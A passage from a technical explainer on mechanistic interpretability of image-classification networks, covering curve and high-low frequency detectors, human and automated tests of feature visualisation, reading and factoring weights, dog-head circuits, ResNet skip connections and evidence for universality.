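A tuning curve is a plot of the channel's response while one property of the image changes. The OpenAI group rotated photographs that activate curve detectors and recorded the response of each channel in the family. Each response formed a bump around one preferred angle, and as one channel's response faded, another's rose, so that together they covered nearly all orientations. (Channels that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill the remaining gaps.)

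Drawings give more control than photographs. The group rendered curves with every combination of orientation and curvature and measured 3b:379's response to each. The most effective curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, even though they were lines with no object or background. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

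The group also tested drawings of angles to see whether the channel responds to curves or to any shape with the right orientation. The channel responded when one side of the angle lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the angle as a whole best matched that curve. As the group gradually rounded the corner, the strongest response increased. The channel also responds to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. This is partly a matter of definition, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

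In the study's most awkward result, changes to the same drawings that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. On a map of the response by orientation and curvature, the active region broke up into thin wisps instead of forming a smooth area. Similar fragility appears as early as the network's second convolutional layer, so it is not limited to curves. The researchers varied only orientation and curvature, and they expected that changing pixels freely would produce worse failures.

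Drawn stimuli can also mislead an analyst who has the wrong properties in mind. Channel 4a:406, in the next module, is better described as a detector for tilted circles, because the photographs it responds to show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. When the only stimulus is a flat curve drawn at different angles, the channel looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles for no apparent reason.

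### Four claims in one name

Calling 3b:379 a curve detector combines several claims, which the OpenAI group separated.

*Causality* means that the curve itself activates the channel, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. The evidence for this is strong. Line drawings that contain only a curve activate the channel, and optimising an image from noise to activate it also produces curves.

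*Generality* means that the channel responds to curves of many sizes, colours, textures and levels of brightness. The drawings support this, but the fragility limits it, because the channel may respond to one curve and not to another that looks almost the same.

*Purity* means that the channel has no important second function. This is the hardest claim to establish because it requires ruling out every other important function. The diversity term and the hand labels make a strong second preference unlikely, but a weak one could be present in the 45% of the output that came from images without a labelled curve.

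*Family* means that the channels together cover all orientations, which could be false even if 3b:379 were a perfect curve detector.

Arguments about whether a channel "really" detects something are often about only one of these. When a classifier may be relying on asphalt to recognise cars, causality matters most, and a wide selection of photographs does little to establish it if all the cars are on roads.

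### Testing the pictures on people

An analyst who understands a channel should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of prediction on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activate a channel strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs also activates the channel strongly, a task where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

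With visualisations as references, participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they reached 92% and answered almost four seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance. The main experiment had only 10 participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that earlier researchers had selected as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

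Defenders of feature visualisation could answer that this task doesn't require separating causes from correlations. Someone who mistakes a dog-eye channel for a dog-face channel will still choose the right photograph, because dog eyes and dog faces nearly always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested causes directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a 90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

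| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed sets or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No participants: choose the copy where the main object is less covered | 63% |

Visualisations helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only slightly higher, so inattentive participants don't explain the result. A 90-pixel square is coarse and may cover both the eye and the face, which would partly hide the one advantage that visualisations have over photographs in theory. Even so, this test should have shown that advantage, and it did not.

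The earlier choice task is flawed because participants can answer correctly by elimination, rejecting whichever photograph looks like the weakly activating references. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with a ResNet-50 but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the channel's range, which show almost nothing about what it prefers. Participants still got 60% right. The figure was 53.6% for a vision transformer (a network that is not convolutional), so scores from different models are not directly comparable.

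Elimination probably inflated the 82% and 92%, and the condition without references could not have revealed this. But elimination doesn't explain the advantage of photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating reference and no weak ones, photographs still led by 73% to 65%.

### Larger models and automated scores

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that channels in larger networks were no easier to interpret, even though having more channels could let each one do a simpler job. The study used the same choice task on 767 channels and other units from nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model. None was easier to interpret than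 GoogLeNet, the oldest, and people scored slightly lower on the two newest designs.

In the study's standard task, the new photographs come from the two extremes of the channel's range. For two of the models, the researchers instead took them from the 99th percentile and the corresponding low end. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualisations. People who have seen the images that activate a channel most strongly can recognise others that do the same, but they can predict little about images that activate it slightly less. For an analyst, this is direct evidence for sampling every activation level, as the OpenAI group did.

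Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that imitates human judgments of how similar two images are. For each new photograph, they compute its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other, the chance of a correct choice is

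p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The channel's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score correlates at 0.80 with human accuracy per channel, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also correctly predicted results for channels not yet tested on people. When the researchers tested the highest- and lowest-scoring channels in two networks, people found the first group easy and the second hard.

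They then computed the score for over 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet had the highest score, and models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. As a ResNet-50 trained, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined. The researchers suspect that early training produces simple detectors for colours and shapes, which more complex ones later replace.

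If that is right, a falling score may mean only that the channels are harder to recognise from a few pictures, not that they have become incoherent. The score measures whether the images that activate a channel most look alike and differ from those that activate it least. It doesn't measure anything about the middle of the range. Because the formula includes similarity to the weakly activating images, a channel can score well through elimination, as in the human task.

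*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) separately scores how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the set contains several distinct themes. Instead of having participants choose between two images, Colin and colleagues ask them either to click where they expect a feature to respond in a new photograph or to describe the feature in their own words. So far they have tested only six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels. Features that responded to a small, compact region were easier to locate and describe. Participants described DINOv2's features with the most confidence, but that model ranked last for how well they located the features and how closely their descriptions agreed. An analyst's feeling of having understood a channel is therefore weak evidence that they have understood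 it.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of the range

Feature visualisation finds the image at which a function is largest. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined how much this reveals about the function's other values. Suppose a channel's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and an analyst knows that its activation has a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. One function that fits stays below 0.01 until just before input 1, then rises sharply. Another rises above 0.99 just after input 0 and stays there. At input 0.5 the two differ by almost the whole range, and the analyst can't tell from the extremes which is the real one. Guessing an activation of 0.5 for every input will never be wrong by more than 0.5.

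Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the analyst knows that the function is a trained neural network, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it never decreases. Prediction also fails for a linear function of several pixels, because the image that maximizes it reveals only the sign of each pixel's weight, not its size. Only constant functions and linear functions of one input are fully predictable. If the analyst knows that the activation changes slowly enough from one image to the next, the images with the lowest and highest activation can at least show whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. The wisps in the response of 3b:379 suggest that real channels don't change that slowly.

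Like the theorem about heatmaps by Bilodeau and colleagues, this theorem describes the worst case, and people do predict the responses of trained channels better than chance. It applies equally to looking only at the photographs that activate a channel most strongly. It rules out inferring how a channel behaves in the middle of its activation range from how it behaves at the ends, but an analyst can measure the middle directly.

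Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 processes visualisations and photographs. They used the class outputs in the last layer, where it is clear what each one should respond to. If a visualisation for "crocodile" activates the output in the same way as photographs of crocodiles do, both should activate similar units in earlier layers. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. It was about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that activations for a crocodile visualisation were no more like those for crocodile photographs than activations for pizza photographs were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

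Some of this is unsurprising, since visualisations have strange colours and textures, and early layers respond to colour and texture. The experiment also covered only class outputs, which are much further from the pixels than 3b:379. But it shows that an image can strongly activate an output by a largely different route than photographs do. A visualisation may correctly show what an output responds to strongly and still be a poor guide to how the network recognises a real crocodile.

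Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in ResNet-50, 0.69% of the total, that never respond to any image in the ImageNet training set. The visualisations of these channels look just as rich as the others, so a visualisation alone doesn't reveal that a channel is idle, though a quick check of its activations on real photographs would. InceptionV1 has no such channels. The researchers also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations display unrelated patterns while hardly changing its accuracy.

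In a preliminary test on InceptionV1, people found channels easier to interpret when the gradient kept roughly the same direction over the first steps of the optimisation. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, but it suggests that training networks to have simpler channels could make their visualisations more reliable.

### Visualisation as one line of evidence

The OpenAI group had never proposed to rely on visualisations alone. They wrote that there is no substitute for looking at how a channel responds to real images, and that an analyst is unlikely to miss anything big if every method gives the same result. This is a good reply for 3b:379, because even without the optimised images, the drawn curves show that curves cause the response, and the labelled photographs cover the whole range of activations.

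The reply is weaker for the thousands of channels that nobody has studied this closely. The group also held that visualisations and dataset examples, which software can display within seconds, are strong evidence together. But in the occlusion experiment, people did no better with both as references (five photographs and four visualisations) than with either kind alone. A full study is also slow. The group had expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and took months.

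An analyst interested in one channel can still run a shorter version of the study. To check whether the channel detects wheels, they could look at photographs that activate it at several levels, then paste a wheel onto a picture of grass and remove the wheels from a picture of a car on asphalt. If the channel responds to the wheel on grass but not to the car without wheels, it detects wheels rather than roads, at least in those pictures.

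## Reading the weights that build one feature from others

Testing a channel with edited photographs can show that it responds to wheels, but not how the network detects them. To learn that, the analyst has to look at the weights connecting the channel to earlier ones. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare this to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as instructions and the channels as unnamed variables. Feature visualisations can serve as provisional names for the channels.

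An analyst can learn little from a weight without understanding the channels at both ends. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. If the understood neurons were scattered at random, the group would understand both ends of only 9% of all connections, but 64% of those between early layers. This helps explain why most of the worked examples come from early layers.

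### The grid between two channels

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Each pair of input and output channels therefore has a small grid of weights, one for each offset. A positive weight in the grid's top left corner means the output channel's activation rises when the input channel is active above and to the left of the current position, and a negative weight there means it falls.

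Here are two simplified grids for a later channel that detects an arch, like the top of a circle. The earlier channels detect shorter pieces of curve, either with the same orientation as the arch or upside down:

```
same orientation        upside down
 0  0  0  0  0           0  0  0  0  0
 0  2  2  2  0           0 -1 -1 -1  0
 2 -1 -1 -1  2          -1  0  0  0 -1
 0  0  0  0  0           0  0  0  0  0
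 0  0  0  0  0           0  0  0  0  0
```

Suppose the earlier channel for the same orientation has an activation of 1 at the five positions, forming an arch, where the weights are 2. These positions add 5 × 2 = 10 to the later channel's sum. If the same arch lies one row lower, three of its positions fall on the −1s and two on 0s, so the sum is −3 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Upside-down pieces along the original arch would subtract 5 from the sum.

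The later channel adds up the results of applying grids like these to all its inputs. Channel 3b:379, the curve detector from the previous section, receives input from 256 channels through 5×5 grids, which makes 6,400 weights, too many for a person to take in at once.

### Choosing connections and grouping channels

As a shortcut, analysts usually look only at the input channels with the largest weights. They can rank the channels by the norm of each grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For the grids above, the norms are √23 ≈ 4.8 and √5 ≈ 2.2. They then draw the top few grids side by side, each next to a feature visualisation of its input channel.

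This ranking ignores how active the input channels usually are. A weight of 3 from a channel that rarely exceeds 0.1 usually adds at most 0.3, while a weight of 0.5 from a channel that often reaches 10 can add 5. It therefore makes sense to check an input's typical activations before dismissing it.

The analyst can also slice the array by offset. Each offset has one weight per input channel, and together these weights define a direction in the earlier layer. Feature visualisation can draw a picture of that direction, showing what the later channel responds to at that offset. For a car detector in layer 4c, the pictures show windows above wheels. This gives a quick overview, but a single picture per offset can't show that a channel responds to several unrelated things in the same place.

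When many input channels have similar grids, it is easier to treat them as a group. Voss and colleagues do this with one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the weight from input channel c at offset p as

w(p, c) ≈ s₁(p) × h₁(c) + s₂(p) × h₂(c) + …

Each h lists how strongly each input channel belongs to a group, and the corresponding s is a single grid for the whole group. The method forces the h values to be zero or positive but allows both signs in the grids. A group can therefore excite in one place and inhibit in another, but its members never cancel each other.

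With three groups, an analyst can display all the weights into a channel as one small colour image, using red, green and blue for the three grids. Voss and colleagues recommend this as a first check because it needs no knowledge of the input channels and shows whether the weights have any spatial structure. It also revealed unusual horizontal bands in the weights of the last layers of networks that, like InceptionV1, average each channel over all positions before the class scores.

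Factoring has drawbacks. A group, like a channel, may mix unrelated features. Because the ReLU acts on individual channels, a group's activation also behaves less simply than a channel's. If an analyst factors each later channel separately, each gets its own set of groups, which makes it hard to combine the results into a picture of the network.

### Multiplying weights across a bottleneck

The channels in InceptionV1's 1×1 bottlenecks are often polysemantic because they have to carry so much information, so their weights are hard to interpret. Expanded weights skip them by multiplying the two layers' weights and adding up all the routes:

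expanded weight from c to o at offset p = Σ_b (weight from c to b) × (weight from b to o at p)

where b runs over the bottleneck channels. Suppose c reaches o through two of them. The weights into the bottleneck are 0.5 and −1, and the weights out of it are 4 and 1. The expanded weight is 0.5 × 4 + (−1) × 1 = 1.

This is exact as long as both bottleneck channels stay active. If c is the only active input, with an activation of 1 and no biases, the second bottleneck channel gets −1 and its ReLU outputs 0. Only the first route then contributes, so o receives 2 instead of 1. Ignoring one ReLU can therefore make the expanded weight wrong by a factor of two.

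In practice, researchers replace every nonlinear step with its closest linear equivalent and take the gradient of the later channel with respect to the earlier layer, rather than multiplying the arrays directly. This works over any number of layers, and the grids grow as that number increases.

Channel 3b:208, for example, responds to an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs are channels in module 3a that distinguish black and white from colour. These inputs give only a rough idea that 3b:208 has something to do with missing colour. The expanded weights to the layer before 3a combine the effects of all those 3a channels, and so directly show a preference for no colour in the centre. Weights expanded over still more layers tend to form smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues found these shapes typical of the network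 but didn't know how to interpret them.

### How the network assembles a curve

The curve detectors in module 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues found that these detectors get their main inputs from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous module. Where an earlier detector has the same orientation as the later one, the strong positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it, as in the simplified grid above. Short pieces of curve therefore excite the later detector when they are tangent to the curve it detects, at any point along that curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

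An early detector whose orientation differs slightly from the later detector's tends to have stronger weights on the side of the curve that it matches better. Olah and colleagues compared later detectors with different orientations and found that the pattern of weights rotated with them. If an early detector for angle φ connects to a later one for angle ψ through a grid of weights, the detectors for φ + 30° and ψ + 30° connect through roughly the same grid turned by 30°. An analyst who understands one detector in the family therefore largely understands the others.

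These weights help explain the measurements from the previous section. Photographs of curves more than 45° away from the preferred angle pushed the activation of 3b:379 far below zero. If the channel merely lacked weights for such curves, its activation would have stayed near its resting level. The weights also support the claim that the channel has no important second function. Such a function would need strong weights from channels unrelated to curves, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign of any, though they found many smaller weights whose role they couldn't explain.

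Later layers use the curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces.

### Writing the same detector by hand

To check whether their explanation of the curve detectors left out anything essential, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a short Python program that set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, without training the network or copying InceptionV1's weights.

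The program follows the steps the researchers read off the trained network. Filters that respond to small striped patches combine into rough line detectors. These combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which combine into full curve detectors. At each step, the program places positive weights along the shape that the next layer should detect, then rotates this pattern to produce detectors for the other orientations.

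The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks and plotted the responses. The hand-written detectors approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The comparison doesn't give a single measure of how closely they match, but it shows that the explanation based on tangent curves is specific enough to produce a working detector.

The trained detectors respond to curves in photographs across many colours and textures, while the hand-written ones are much less robust to this variation. The trained weights therefore compute more than shape, and some of the weights that the hand-written version leaves out probably provide this robustness. The experiment shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but a network that works like the trained one on drawings can still work differently on photographs.

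### High-low frequency detectors from two groups

Curve detectors are an easy case because people expected a vision network to have them and could guess how it might build one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) examines a family that nobody had expected. Fifteen channels in module 3a respond to fine detail (high frequency) on one side and a smooth area (low frequency) on the other. Photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird. The channels also fire where there is no object boundary, for instance at the text of a watermark.

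Each channel prefers a particular direction of change. The network could build this preference from earlier detectors that already have a direction. An earlier detector for a vertical change would then have a stripe of positive weights along the vertical boundary. Alternatively, the network could combine earlier directionless detectors for fine and smooth texture, arranged on opposite sides. Their weight grids would then be positive on one side and negative on the other.

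The weights support the second explanation. For channel 3a:110, most of the strong inputs from the preceding layer either excite on the left and inhibit on the right or do the reverse. All the other detectors in the family have the same two groups of inputs, with the grids turned to different angles.

Schubert and colleagues then applied NMF to the weights into six of the detectors. This would be about 10,000 numbers (six detectors, 192 input channels and nine offsets), but two groups captured the main pattern. A simplified version for a detector with fine detail on the right looks like this:

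```
fine texture        smooth texture
-1  0  1             1  0 -1
-2  0  2             2  0 -2
-1  0  1             1  0 -1
```

If both sides contain the same fine texture, the first grid gives −4 + 4 = 0, so texture that doesn't change doesn't activate the detector. If the right side has fine texture and the left is smooth, the two grids give 4 + 4 = 8 when each group has an activation of 1.

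No single input channel dominates either group. The five largest memberships range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the fine-texture group and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the smooth-texture group. To check that the groups represent frequency in general and not particular patterns, the researchers measured their responses to artificial textures. The responses varied with frequency but changed little with orientation.

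The architecture may have made the groups easier to find, because the connections pass through a bottleneck, and combining a 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 convolution resembles NMF. But the bottleneck has 96 channels, so it doesn't by itself force the weights into two groups, and similar groups also appear in networks without it. A few inputs fit the groups less neatly. For example, channel 181 in the preceding layer responds to texture contrast and already has a spatial structure, yet its weights to one of the detectors follow the same pattern as those of the fine-texture channels.

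### When multiplied weights cancel

The next module uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 channels in 3b most strongly connected to the family, eight help detect some kind of boundary. They usually respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. Channel 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries and has positive weights both from detectors for fine detail on the left and from those for fine detail on the right. This suits its task, but it means that expanded weights don't work here.

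To see why, let u be the amount of fine texture on the right minus the amount on the left. One detector outputs ReLU(u) and its mirror image outputs ReLU(−u). A boundary detector that adds the two with weights of 1 computes

ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) = |u|

It responds to any difference in texture, whatever the direction. But removing the ReLUs leaves u + (−u) = 0, so the expanded weight from u to the boundary detector is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0:

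| u | ReLU(u) | ReLU(−u) | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Voss and colleagues found this in the real network. Channel 89 in the layer before 3a strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector 3b:345, yet the expanded weights between channel 89 and 3b:345 are close to zero. An analyst who looked only at the expanded weights would conclude that fine texture doesn't matter to the boundary detector.

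They suggest three remedies. An analyst can compute the gradient for a particular photograph, which in the example is 1 when u = 3 and −1 when u = −3. The analyst can also look for the largest gradient that any image could produce, or collect gradients from many images and factor them into typical cases, which here would separate the 1s from the −1s. Averaging the gradients would bring back the original problem, because gradients from images with fine texture on the left would cancel those from images with fine texture on the right.

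Weights are appealing to read because they are the same for every image, and all three give up some of that advantage. Expanded weights are safer to use when they skip only a single bottleneck, because they then ignore fewer nonlinearities. Large expanded weights are then worth investigating, but small ones don't prove that two features are unrelated.

### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dogs, so InceptionV1 devotes many channels to dogs. Olah and colleagues traced how some of these channels come to detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. The circuit spans four layers, three of which keep two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the channels in one pathway have negative weights to their counterparts in the other. Finally, channels that respond to both pathways detect heads facing either way.

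A simpler design would look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. It would also produce a channel that responds to dog heads facing either way, so dataset examples alone might not distinguish the two designs. The weights show that the network uses the arrangement of the parts, because they vary with position. In the channels for a head with a neck, the positive weights from head detectors appear only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that snouts facing either way end up at the same point.

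Mutual inhibition can make the final channel respond to evidence for either head direction but not to equal evidence for both, as in the logical operation XOR. Suppose l and r measure the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position, and the inhibition is as strong as the excitation. The final channel then computes ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), which is 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 0 when the inputs are equal. If the inhibition were half as strong, the output when both inputs are 1 would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so how closely the real circuit resembles XOR depends on the size of its negative weights. Olah and colleagues claim only that it has some XOR-like properties. They also note that heads influence the final detectors through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways.

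This formula has the same form as the one for boundary detectors. Expanded weights that skip the two pathways would therefore hide much of the structure that makes the circuit interesting, so the analyst has to read the circuit layer by layer.

### Editing the circuit

If the account of the dog-head circuit is right, damaging the right-facing pathway should mainly affect animals that face right. Olah reported in his talk that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

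This is better evidence than another set of pictures, because the analyst could have been wrong. But Olah stated the result in a single line, without error rates. A convincing version would report how often the network misclassified animals facing each way before and after the edit. Mirroring every photograph would be a good control, since both versions would show the same animal against the same background. Removing the left-facing detector should produce the opposite result.

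Even then, the edit would test only part of the explanation. Removing a channel shows that later layers need it for right-facing animals, but not that the two pathways inhibit each other. To test that, an analyst could set only the negative weights between them to zero, which should make the left-facing channels respond more strongly to right-facing heads. Hand edits also depend on having found the right channels. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls this style of weight reading a promising template for interpreting convolutional networks, but looks for circuits automatically, by pruning.

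### The long tail of small weights

Looking only at the largest weights leaves out most connections. Whether this matters depends on how the small contributions combine. Suppose five inputs each contribute 10 to a channel's sum, for a total of 50, and another 250 each contribute either 0.3 or −0.3. If the signs are random, the small contributions mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 × √250 ≈ 5 in either direction, a tenth of the total from the large ones. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 75 or −75, which outweighs the five large ones.

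Small contributions could line up like this when a feature is in superposition, because the network then spreads it over many channels and no single weight stands out. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic channels are a reason to suspect the tail contains something important, but they didn't know how much of the network's behaviour the tail accounts for. The hand-written detectors' failure on colour and texture suggests that, at least for curves, the parts left out of a simple explanation have some effect on real photographs.

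Training networks with fewer connections might remove the tail of small weights. But findings about these sparse networks may not carry over to ordinary ones, which could use their small weights for something that sparse networks do differently or not at all.

### Skip connections

Unlike InceptionV1, a ResNet has shortcuts around its blocks. A shortcut usually adds the block's input to its result without any learned weights, so an analyst who reads only the block's weights will miss this contribution. Tracing a feature to its origin can therefore require going back through many blocks. ResNets also rescale each channel after a convolution, so a positive weight inhibits the channel if its scale factor is negative.

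Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, measured how much the shortcut matters in the smallest member of the family. For each channel, he optimised one image to activate the block's input and another to activate the block's own result before the addition. He then compared how strongly the two images activate the sum:

mix ratio = (output for the input's image) / (output for the block's image)

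A high ratio means that the old feature skips the block, a low ratio means that the block overwrites it, and a ratio near 1 means that the output mixes the old feature with the block's result. Blocks that change the number of channels, where the shortcut has its own convolution, mostly overwrote the old features. The blocks with a plain shortcut had a wider range of ratios, except for the last one.

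In these blocks, channels with a high ratio had significantly smaller weights. This undermines the rule of looking at the largest weights first. A channel with tiny incoming weights would hardly respond to anything in InceptionV1, but in a ResNet, small weights may mean only that the block leaves an important feature unchanged. Longon suspected that the block erases an old feature by inhibiting it with negative activations, but the evidence was mixed.

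In a second study, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) looked for channels that combine two sizes of the same feature. The block's input has a smaller receptive field and might detect a small version, while the block's result detects a large one. Adding them would give a channel that responds to both sizes, much as the dog-head circuit combines two directions. Longon counted a channel as scale invariant if enlarging the input's optimised image increased the activation of the block's result, and if the input's and block's images activated the sum to within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

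| Block | Channels that passed | Share of block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18% |

No channel passed in the other blocks he examined. Some of the 77 look convincing, such as detectors for small and large cylinders.

To test whether the scale-invariant channels help the network classify objects at different sizes, Longon replaced their activations in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 with averages. For comparison, he did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen channels, ten times per block. He then cropped and enlarged the ImageNet validation images by five different amounts. Relative to replacing the random channels, replacing the scale-invariant channels did more damage on the enlarged images than on the originals. He had selected random channels that did at least about as much damage on the originals, which makes it less likely that the scale-invariant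 channels were simply more useful overall.

The effect was small but consistent. The study's method of identifying the channels is weaker, since optimised images are a poor guide to how a channel responds to ordinary photographs. Longon suggests a better test based on weights. If a block's input and result detect the same feature at two sizes, the circuits that build them should also be scaled copies of each other. He hadn't yet made that comparison.

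### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality, from similar-looking detectors in four networks. For better evidence, they said, researchers would need to show that the networks share the same features, not just correlated ones, and that the same weights connect these features over several layers.

Schubert and colleagues went part of the way for high-low frequency detectors. They found individual channels of this kind in several networks, at similar depths. Where they also factored the weights, they again got a group for fine texture and a group for smooth texture, with nearly opposite grids:

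| Network | Detectors, by depth | Same two groups |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | 29% | yes |
| InceptionV3 | depth not given | yes |
| InceptionV4 | 33% | not reported |
| ResNetV2-50 | 29% | yes |

The two NMF groups represented the same two kinds of texture each time, and their grids had opposite signs on opposite sides. This is evidence for a shared circuit as well as a shared feature, although the comparison covers only one step from one layer to the next. The number of groups is not evidence, because the analyst chooses how many NMF returns. The detectors are also simple and appear early, so they provide little evidence about whether another network would handle dog heads in the same way.

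Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the dataset could explain the similarity. The researchers also found candidate detectors for three directions in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. But sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds are common in almost any collection of photographs, so networks trained on other collections might well learn the same detectors. A dataset without that contrast would be a more informative test.

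Neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors, already found in artificial networks, might also exist in animal brains, where no one had yet found them. Olah and colleagues thought that successfully predicting a biological feature from an artificial network would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar, though they hadn't set out to find these detectors. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They trained a convolutional network to predict the recordings, then used it to design 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while still producing at least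 85% of the neuron's highest predicted response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image.

Many of the neurons had receptive fields with two parts, one that preferred a fixed pattern and one that responded to a particular texture even when the texture shifted. To check this, the researchers designed new images with one fixed part and one part filled with texture. The real neurons responded to these images 86% as strongly as to the original 20, compared with 31% for images filled entirely with texture.

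In about three quarters of the neurons, the part that tolerated shifts also preferred finer detail. When Ding and colleagues gave their predictive model striped images with natural object outlines, 99% of the modelled neurons preferred images that contained a boundary. For 39%, the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in frequency, and for another 38% they differed in both frequency and orientation. They point out that this preference closely resembles that of the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

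The resemblance is good evidence that a contrast between fine and smooth texture is useful to very different visual systems, but weaker evidence that they share the same feature. The mouse neurons respond to a shifting texture on one side and a fixed pattern on the other, whereas the grids in InceptionV1 are nearly mirror images. The frequency preferences also come partly from the predictive model, which is itself a convolutional network, so some of the resemblance could come from the model. The tests on living neurons and the repetition with other model designs reduce this concern, but the test with striped outlines was run only on the model.

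Ding and colleagues also analysed a dataset of mouse neurons' activity and physical connections. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the sending neuron. On the researchers' index, the average increase was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for nearby pairs without a connection. This fits the idea that the brain builds tolerant features from less tolerant ones, as the dog-head circuit does. But the analysis covered only 19 sending neurons, and it doesn't show whether the mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields get their preference by combining separate inputs for fine and smooth texture.

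## Splitting channels that respond to several unrelated things

An analyst can interpret the weights between two channels only after working out what each channel responds to, and some channels respond to several unrelated things. Channel 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues optimised images to activate the channel, the images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that all three share.

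Suppose 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, has a large positive weight to a later channel that responds to trucks and to dogs' paws. Training may have made the weight positive because car fronts are evidence for trucks, or because cat legs look like paws. The other four combinations, such as cat faces and trucks, may be side effects that weights from other channels have to cancel. If each channel had five meanings, a path through three channels would have 125 possible combinations of meanings.

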